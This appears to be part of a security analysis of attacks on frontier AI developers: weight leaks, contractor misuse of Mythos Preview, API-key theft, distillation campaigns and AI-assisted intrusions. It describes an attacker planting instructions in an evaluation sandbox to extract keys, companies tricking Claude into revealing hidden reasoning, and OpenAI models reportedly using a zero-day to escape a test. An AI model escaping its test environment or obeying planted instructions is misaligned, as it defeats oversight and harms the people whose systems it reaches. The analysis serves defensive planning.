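Even an indiscriminate campaign can single out some victims. Help Net Security cites researchers who found that TeamPCP had also released a program that wiped machines if they appeared to be in Iran. The attackers could as easily have written code to check for the names of AI companies and treat their machines differently from the start.

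### How close the attackers came to weights

Public reports of these cases describe stolen credentials, source code, personal data and perhaps training methods, but no confirmed theft of frontier weights. The archive that Hudson Rock analysed is too small to hold the weights of even one frontier model, which run to terabytes. It is 153 gigabytes, or about 340 uncompressed according to SOCRadar. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions another report that puts the stolen material at 195 terabytes. That much data could include weights, but the analyses by CloudSEK, Hudson Rock and SOCRadar describe credentials and build records.

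A thief with a developer's build credentials would still have to find the weights, get permission to read them and move the file out. How hard that is depends on what the stolen credentials give access to. A key that can only publish a package gives no direct access to the weights, but a cloud key may give access to the storage that holds them. SOCRadar found exposed keys for Amazon's cloud from 321 organisations.

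The Hacker News reports that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, is highly confident that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into one of the European Commission's Amazon accounts. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The data wasn't model weights, but an AI company that kept a copy of its weights in a similarly exposed account could have lost them the same way.

The size of a frontier model would give the company some protection against theft, but Lapsus$ claims to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, an AI supplier. A frontier model might contain about that much data, and transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine hours.

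The Ray attacks came nearest to the weights in one respect, because a program on a cluster can often read the models running on it. But most of the exposed clusters probably held nothing comparable to a frontier model, and the attackers mainly wanted the computing power. Frontier developers may separate their clusters from the internet, and their weights from their build systems, well enough to keep an intruder from reaching the weights. These cases don't show whether such defences work, because no public account describes an attacker who reached a frontier developer's build system and then tried to get to its weights.

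An attacker who can alter a package that a training cluster installs could tamper with the training data or the model without copying anything out. Monitoring outgoing traffic for terabyte-sized transfers would not detect this.

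## What attacks on frontier AI developers are publicly known?

Few attacks on frontier developers themselves have become public. In most known cases, the attackers wanted something only an AI company has, but hardly any of them needed the skills of an intelligence agency to get it.

| Case | Attacker | Why this victim? | Method | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer there | He already had access | Copied documents into a notes program, then to a private account | Designs of AI chips and clusters |
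| OpenAI, early 2023 | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Unknown | Broke into the internal messaging system | Staff discussions of AI designs |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown | Meta had shared the weights with many researchers | Posted the files online | The full weights |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee | The customer had early access | Posted the file online | A compressed older model |
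| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors at data-labelling firms | They already worked on Anthropic's platform | Used a flaw in the platform to get a key | About two weeks' use of the model |
| About thirty AI companies, 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal | They might lead to an unreleased Claude model | Planted instructions in automated systems | One AI vendor's keys, but not the model |
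| American developers, since late 2024 | Chinese AI companies, according to American agencies | They have the strongest models | Sent millions of queries through false accounts and middlemen | Answers to train on |

### Weights that leaked from outside the company

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaker presumably had approved access or knew someone who did.

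In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model.

Both developers had already given the file to outsiders, so neither leaker had to get past the developer's security. Nevo's arithmetic about 50 trusted employees applies equally to 50 trusted customers, though the developer knows less about the customers' staff.

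### Stolen conversations and documents

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

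OpenAI has not published the evidence for that belief. If the belief is correct, one person obtained the kind of ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to guard than weights. It is also unclear whether he set out to attack OpenAI or found a way in and then looked around.

Linwei Ding's victim was his employer, Google, where he worked as a software engineer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions his 2024 indictment for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to prosecutors, he pasted text from internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. Google's monitoring did not catch this at the time. The documents described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI clusters.

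In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that a government sent him. RAND's scheme would class Ding as an OC3 attacker because of his access, although his method required hardly any money or technical skill.

### Who used Mythos Preview?

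On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor.

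At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web quoted the company as saying it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems.

Anthropic published a fuller account in its August Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to find that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, locates the flaw in a data collection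 platform and notes that nobody reached weights or customer data.

These are probably two accounts of one event, though neither version of the August account links it to Bloomberg's story. The month and the route through a vendor match, and the two weeks fit the 14 days between the announcement and Bloomberg's article. The press described a forum with one contractor among its members, while Anthropic described several contractors and did not mention a forum. Both could be true if the contractors shared their access.

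Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then, outsiders had been able to use the model for about two weeks, and their access came to light only because of an outside tip.

If the contractors found their route before it gave access to Mythos Preview, the attack would count as opportunistic under Verizon's old definition, even though it reached one of the world's most closely guarded models.

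### A criminal who wanted an unreleased model

The clearest case of a criminal targeting AI companies for what they hold comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its models. Anthropic describes the attacker, whom it calls GTG-50020, as a financially motivated Russian speaker who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those intrusions, he stole about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or by selling it.

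He then attacked an AI vendor, which Anthropic does not name. The vendor ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems. The attacker planted malicious instructions there and used them to extract the credentials the sandbox held, including the vendor's working keys for models from several AI providers. From then on, his tools automatically used the vendor's keys in place of his own, so the vendor paid for further attacks on itself and on others.

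Next he attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using the same infrastructure. He repeated a method that had worked, with small changes for each company. For each target, his AI agents worked from a file that specified what they could attack, and they searched for weaknesses in parallel. Other agents retested the findings to see whether they gave working access. He also used a freely available penetration-testing program that found and exploited flaws without supervision.

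His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed. According to Anthropic, the stolen keys came from customers' systems, and he never got into Anthropic's own. Anthropic does not explain what stopped him at each attempt, or how many of the thirty companies lost anything, so his failure is weak evidence of which defences worked.

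This was a targeted attack by someone with modest resources, the combination that Schneier's classification left out. Anthropic does not give the attacker's budget or headcount, but four days is about the upper limit for an amateur operation in RAND's classification, and the attacker's experience suggests that OC2 is the closer match.

Thirty targeted attacks in four days do not fit Herley's division between scalable and targeted attacks. The attacker could reuse the same method because AI companies connect similar tools in similar ways, as the retail chains in Verizon's early cases did.

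### What opportunists usually want

Most criminals who gain access to the systems of an AI company or its customers have simpler aims. According to Anthropic's report, thieves can sell a stolen AI key or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense, and their activity will at first look like the owner's.

Criminals search public code, websites, chatbots and phone apps for keys that developers left in them by mistake. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys, without picking particular victims. Anthropic suspects that he worked with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

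The keys then pass through brokers to resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and switch to another key when one stops working. One reseller, a group Anthropic calls GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model, while its software stole the buyers' Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers. Another scheme offered fake copies of popular AI coding tools, including Claude Code. The fake copies kept collecting new credentials from the victim's machine even after the victim had replaced the old ones.

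Some thieves use the keys themselves. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks, and a lone hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. Others target the processors directly, as in the attacks on exposed Ray clusters.

The other common goal is to steal data for extortion, and suppliers are good targets because each holds many customers' secrets. Another suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The theft from Mercor, after the LiteLLM compromise, was a similar case in the AI industry.

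These criminals don't need the weights. A stolen key is a few dozen characters long and brings in money the same day, whereas a terabyte of weights is slow to move and, if Banerjee is right, hard to sell. The thefts still do considerable harm to a frontier developer, because its customers are billed for the stolen use and investigators may blame those customers for what the thief did.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

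In distillation, a company sends a large number of questions or programming tasks to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar replies. Companies routinely distill their own models to get cheaper versions. A company can also distill a competitor's model if it can get enough replies. Google Cloud calls the hostile version model extraction and notes that it works through legitimate access, so the attacker doesn't need to break in.

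On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. AI models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

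The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that Beijing directed them. The article also reports the agencies' objection that the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million, supposedly the cost of DeepSeek's training, leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

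Anthropic published its own counts that month, covering only attacks on Claude. It attributed these attacks to seven Chinese companies, five of which are also on the agencies' list.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
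| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. It alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to sell access to American models and collect the customers' prompts.

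Anthropic's Risk Report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, defines a distillation attack as successful if it gathers about 10,000 transcripts and noticeably improves the student model on risky skills such as hacking. All five companies in the table gathered many times that number. The counts don't measure whether the student models improved on those skills, and not every exchange was used as training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

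Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the companies needed intermediaries, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". The operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen card numbers, and also use stolen API keys. A key that a criminal found in a phone app can therefore help a rival copy the model. Several companies may share a network. Anthropic found that some of the accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

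The most valuable thing to copy is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic therefore keeps the full reasoning and shows users a summary, and each reply includes only a reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger attack.

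Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as thieves, and outsiders cannot check how it linked anonymous accounts to particular companies. The agencies' advisory broadly supports Anthropic's claims, but it may be partly based on what American developers told the agencies.

### The Chinese response

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the U.S. government of protecting a monopoly and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations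 and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the claims smears.

The commerce ministry had already responded to threats of sanctions over Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies also say. The American complaint is mainly about the false accounts, the stolen keys and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. In Xinhua's report, the spokesperson did not address these methods. Distilling a freely downloadable Chinese model with its publisher's permission is quite different from using them.

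### Does distillation reduce the motive to steal weights?

A rival that can already copy much of a model gains less by stealing it. Suppose that a model's weights would be worth $100 million to a competitor, and that distillation gives it $60 million of that value. A theft then adds only $40 million. If the developer manages to block distillation completely, a theft adds the full $100 million, and the competitor can justify spending two and a half times as much on it. (The figures are invented.)

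According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Risk Report says the incentive to steal weights is growing partly because other extraction routes are closing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, argued in April that companies which depend on distillation will struggle as developers get better at stopping it. Those companies would also have more reason to look for another way to get the model, though Axios reports his argument as reassurance.

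The effect is still limited because developers have not blocked this kind of copying. Anthropic found that its defences clearly reduced what a student model learned about coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. The company did not consider the defences highly robust against deliberate evasion, and at the time they covered only its Fable 5 model. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it thought weaker. Schneier's remark about being harder to rob than the next company applies to a rival like this, which is willing to copy any of several strong models.

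Distillation is also a poor substitute for the weights in some ways. The student model learns only what the teacher's answers reveal, and querying a competitor's model exposes the requests to that competitor, whereas anyone with the weights can run the model privately. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, exposing Chinese surveillance footage and working passwords for a Russian government database to an American company.

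The public cannot distil a model that its developer has not released. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Banerjee thinks unreleased models are also the ones a lagging country has most reason to steal, so distillation does little to weaken that motive.

A Reuters review of research papers, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces also use distillation widely.

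### No confirmed theft by a state

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. Suppose that a planner thought it 20 percent likely that a state had succeeded by now, and gave any such theft a 10 percent chance of coming to light. After hearing nothing, the planner should lower the estimate to

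(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 percent

If a theft had an 80 percent chance of coming to light, the same silence would bring the estimate down to about 5 percent.

The chance is probably low. The victim may not notice the theft, as the long espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data suggest. A victim that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a much smaller loss. The thief also has strong reason to hide the theft.

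The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against thefts in which the thief shares the model than against those in which the thief keeps it private. Users linked the leaked Mistral model to Mistral from its answers, so if a stolen frontier model were offered publicly, users would probably soon suspect where it came from.

The distillation campaigns are also indirect evidence, because Alibaba would have had little reason to send Claude up to three million requests a day through false accounts if it could run Claude itself. The leading Chinese companies therefore probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. An intelligence agency could still have them and not share them, perhaps because a sudden improvement in a domestic company's models would reveal the theft.

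### Attacks on the buildings

States have damaged data centres more openly. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. At the time, Iran was retaliating against targets across the Gulf.

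These were ordinary cloud sites that served many kinds of customers, so the strikes are not evidence that a state singled out a frontier developer. But AI companies rent much of their computing power from the same few cloud providers, and a drone strike on a provider's site can harm its tenants as much as its owner. RAND's levels cover only theft, so they don't measure this risk. A developer can reduce it by keeping copies of its models and spare computing capacity in another region, although each extra copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft.

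## Has AI given low-resource attackers the abilities of states?

One criminal was able to attack about thirty AI companies in four days because AI agents did most of the work. From this case and others like it, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. In Anthropic's view, both kinds of attacker can now get the same advanced abilities and differ mainly in their goals.

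Security researchers call the speed, scale or skill that an attacker gains from AI "uplift". Anthropic described the method behind most of these attacks in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a group Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated the programming tool Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations. Less than a year later, Anthropic found lone criminals and activists using the same method. Some used PentAGI, a free program that coordinates AI agents through the steps of an attack, so they did not have to build such a system themselves.

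### Three cases

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it explore, write scripts and keep trying until it succeeded.

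Three hours is very little time for a security team to react, given that the median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days. But most of these break-ins began with stolen credentials, and criminals were already stealing and selling data this way before they had AI. One attacker also carelessly exposed the address of his own server and several of his access tokens, so AI had evidently not given him an intelligence agency's skill at staying hidden.

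The second group, GTG-10007, looked for zero-days, an activity people associate more closely with states. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. They set up an automated workflow that decompiled the software of network appliances, such as firewalls, turning machine code back into something readable. The AI looked for possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code on a copy of the product and revised it until it worked. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

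Anthropic does not say how many of those were real, but it says the group used its own lab to confirm several new flaws in a major security product. The case is also a weaker example of a low-resource attacker than the students' ages suggest. Anthropic calls it an espionage operation, and the group collected military documents of the kind that state intelligence services want. If a state was behind it, the case shows that states can now get zero-days from less experienced people, but it provides little evidence about whether attackers without state backing are catching up with states.

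GTG-50029 is the best example of one person doing a team's work. In the spring of 2026, this French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign's main technique exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped write and debug the exploit in a single session, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the site, and built a public search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records.

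By RAND's definitions, a month's work by one capable person is roughly an OC2 operation. Few people would have expected an OC2 operation in 2024 to include a new exploit and so much custom software. However, the organizations attacked were much easier targets than a frontier developer, and two-thirds of them apparently kept the hacktivist out.

### What AI does not supply

In these cases, AI let the attackers do more work in less time, found flaws, and made sense of systems they had never seen. Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing. People still chose the victims, checked the results and worked out how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step.

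In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in "orchestration", meaning how well they combine AI agents and tools into a working operation. Orchestration still takes skill, but one person can learn it from freely available software.

States have other advantages that software cannot copy. They can recruit an employee, enter a building, tamper with equipment on its way to a customer, or pay a team for years before it produces anything. An AI agent can run day and night, but that is different from an organisation's ability to wait years for results. RAND's 2024 scores, which rate each route to the weights from 1 to 5, are therefore out of date for some routes and probably still sound for others.

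| Route to the weights | RAND's 2024 scores | Probable effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding individual zero-days | 1 for OC1, 4 for OC3 | Large. Models can search code and write exploits for people who could not do so themselves |
| Holding a large stock of zero-days | 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 | Large if results like GTG-10007's hold up, since a small group could add to its stock every month |
| Bribing an employee | 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 | Small. AI can suggest whom to approach, but the attacker still needs money and a willing insider |
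| Wiretaps | 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 | Small. Someone still has to get access to the line |
| Reading secrets from a machine's emissions | 1 up to OC3, 2 for OC4 | Small. AI may help to interpret the signals, but someone must place equipment near the machine |

If the judgements in the last column are roughly right, AI has moved lone professionals (OC2) closer to crime syndicates in everything they can do remotely. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that an attacker has zero-days, inside access, or better knowledge of the system than its developers have. A lone professional with AI may now have the zero-days and the knowledge, but still lacks inside access.

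Most of the eight routes that RAND considered feasible only for states depend on buildings, hardware or people, so AI changes them little. One exception is reconstructing a model from its answers, which Chinese companies now do on a large scale. Another may be planting a job candidate. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes software that imitates a particular person's face or voice live, and mentions a Swiss businessman who sent several million francs to a fraudster who used a clone of his business partner's voice. A false applicant could use the same software in a video interview.

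Even before AI, states had less of an advantage in stealing ideas than in stealing weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five categories of attacker. Even an amateur can get a talkative engineer at a conference to reveal confidential ideas.

States are also using AI. Anthropic links one group in its report, GTG-20006, to Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't. The group also took over hotels' guest Wi-Fi systems to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Cheap AI may therefore make attackers at both ends of RAND's scale more capable without fully closing the gap between them.

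### Can a victim still tell who attacked it?

Mandiant's cases had already cast doubt on zero-days as a sign of a state, and AI makes both zero-days and custom tools less informative. Suppose that half of all state intrusions show such signs, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Starting from the 14 percent of breaches in which Verizon found state-affiliated attackers, an investigator who sees the signs should put the chance of a state at about 62 percent. If AI raises the figure for other attackers from 5 to 25 percent, the same signs imply only a 25 percent chance. (Apart from Verizon's 14 percent, these figures are invented.)

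What an attacker takes may be better evidence of who he is than how he got in. GTG-20006 copied officials' messages and drone software, while the ShinyHunters affiliates took customer data and demanded payment. But a victim learns what was taken only after the theft, and either kind of attacker could want model weights. A developer therefore has to decide how seriously to respond before knowing who the intruder is.

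Anthropic's evidence is too limited to establish its claim that states and criminals now have the same abilities. Anthropic can observe a state's operation only if the operators use Claude, and an agency would have good reason to keep its most important operations off an American company's servers. Anthropic is therefore comparing criminals with states' less secret operations. The comparison supports the view that AI has narrowed the gap between criminals and routine state espionage (OC4), but it provides very little evidence about top-priority operations (OC5).

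### Tests of the models

Anthropic says that it picked its most notable cases and that they are not typical of misuse. It also has no record of what the same attackers could have done without AI. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) points out that they include only banned accounts on which Anthropic had enough detail. Neither set shows how often an attacker with few resources succeeds.

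Laboratory tests avoid that problem but have others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and compares the models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task the best models complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated to take an expert more than eight hours, so the tests were too easy to measure its limits.

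It is debatable whether this was a sudden jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a U.S. congressional committee that the new models were in line with long-term trends. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80 percent, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's tests are more relevant here because they measure hacking directly. The dispute matters little for a security planner, since even the slower trend would soon make scores from 2024 obsolete.

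AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Both started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. The results are good evidence that a model can carry an intrusion through many steps, but they don't test whether it would get past a frontier developer's security team.

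Most low-resource attackers can't get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In the hacking cases Anthropic has reported, the attackers used its less capable models, and Anthropic could ban them. Models that anyone can download are harder to control because users can run them privately and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that one of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, has similar abilities to closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

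In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later model that is also available to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But in a separate test of writing exploits, according to The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. An attacker who relied on a downloadable model that summer could therefore get a good deal of help moving through a weakly defended network, but much less help breaking into a well-defended one.

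Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during tests, mainly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. It also describes how OpenAI's models used a zero-day to escape a test and reach Hugging Face's systems. Defenders who plan only for criminals looking for easy victims and states pursuing a particular target leave out a third kind of attacker, an AI agent that breaks into systems while pursuing a task.

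### The falling cost of a tailored attack

Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025 that language models would let criminals combine the breadth of the mass attacks Herley describes with the depth of targeted ones, rather than choose between them. They tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A language model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, and raised fewer false alarms. Without human help, a model also discovered that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Searching the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets cost between $60 and $100, or less than a dollar per employee.

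Carlini and colleagues thought that states would gain little because models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Tests in 2026 have made that part of their argument outdated, but the part about cost has held up better.

In the earlier example with invented figures, a targeted attacker spent $100,000 on ten victims and had to make $100,000 from each of his two successes to match the mass attacker. If AI cuts his cost to $100 per victim, he can attack 1,000 victims on the same budget and succeed against 200, so he needs only $1,000 from each success. Even if the automated attack works only a tenth as often, he needs only $10,000 from each.

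$100 is a plausible cost for part of an attack. AISI found that one long attempt at "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models completed the attack, and the costs exclude the initial break-in and the work of turning access into money, which for stolen weights includes finding a buyer. Anthropic observes that AI lowers the attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged.

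The change is smaller for a frontier developer than for the organisations around it. The developer's weights were already valuable enough to justify an expensive, tailored attack, but its suppliers, contractors and junior staff often weren't. Meserole expects attackers to turn to small water, energy and healthcare operators that once weren't worth a skilled person's time, and the same reasoning applies to a small data-labelling firm with a login to an AI company's platform. Specialised cluster software also loses some of the protection of being obscure, because attackers can use a model to study an unfamiliar program with little effort.

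### What defenders gain

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. The dangers they listed include lower barriers for attackers and less time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The statement contains no data, so its weight as evidence depends on what the agencies know from secret sources. They advised exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, limiting access and preparing for breaches, and said that none of this was new, only more urgent. This advice addresses attackers who do familiar things faster, and most of it would do little against an intercepted chip.

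The agencies also urged organisations to use AI in their defence. Mozilla did so with its Firefox browser, in which Mythos Preview found 271 flaws. AISI tried several models on its research platform, and each found weaknesses worth fixing.

It is less clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Rescorla thinks that attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, but most software makers will be searching for flaws at the same time as attackers with similar tools. Both sides are likely to find the same flaws, and some maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI. Mozilla is more hopeful in its account of the Firefox work, arguing that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run.

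AI could also help defenders replace weak code. Rescorla gives the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to Rust, a safer programming language, in under two weeks. But people cannot easily review so much new code, so they have to trust that the AI has not introduced new flaws.

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Organisations in Verizon's data typically took weeks to fix even flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Finding more flaws will not shorten that delay unless AI also speeds up testing and installing the fixes.

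A frontier developer is better placed than most defenders because it can search its own systems for flaws with its newest model before any outsider has access to that model. Mozilla had this advantage only because Anthropic shared its model. The developer can fix its own code straight away, but it may have to wait for a patch for software it gets from others, and an attacker who finds the flaw before the patch arrives can exploit it.

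## Which attackers do AI developers say they can stop?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix that gives the clearest public statement of which attackers a frontier developer expects to stop. As ai.rud.is summarises it, the company designed its protections for model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It left out sophisticated insiders, as well as state attackers that use new chains of zero-days (unknown flaws exploited one after another). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop those attackers.

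Anthropic can speak reliably only about its own security, since it cannot inspect its competitors' systems. But a company has little reason to understate its security in public, so Anthropic's admission about itself is credible.

This scope is slightly narrower than SL3 on RAND's scale. A company at SL3 can probably stop OC3 operations, which include those by crime syndicates and by insiders with sensitive access. Anthropic aims to stop the syndicates but not the insiders who would be hardest to stop.

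It is also unclear whether the scope includes criminals who have a state's tools. Criminals use zero-days too, as they did in the attacks on Oracle's software. Anthropic's scope includes crime syndicates, but a syndicate could attack with a new chain of vulnerabilities, a method that Anthropic says it cannot stop.

### Why the scope stops short of states

Anthropic calls this set of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's numbering does not match RAND's. The company first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model had not required ASL-3, but the company expected that models in the near future might.

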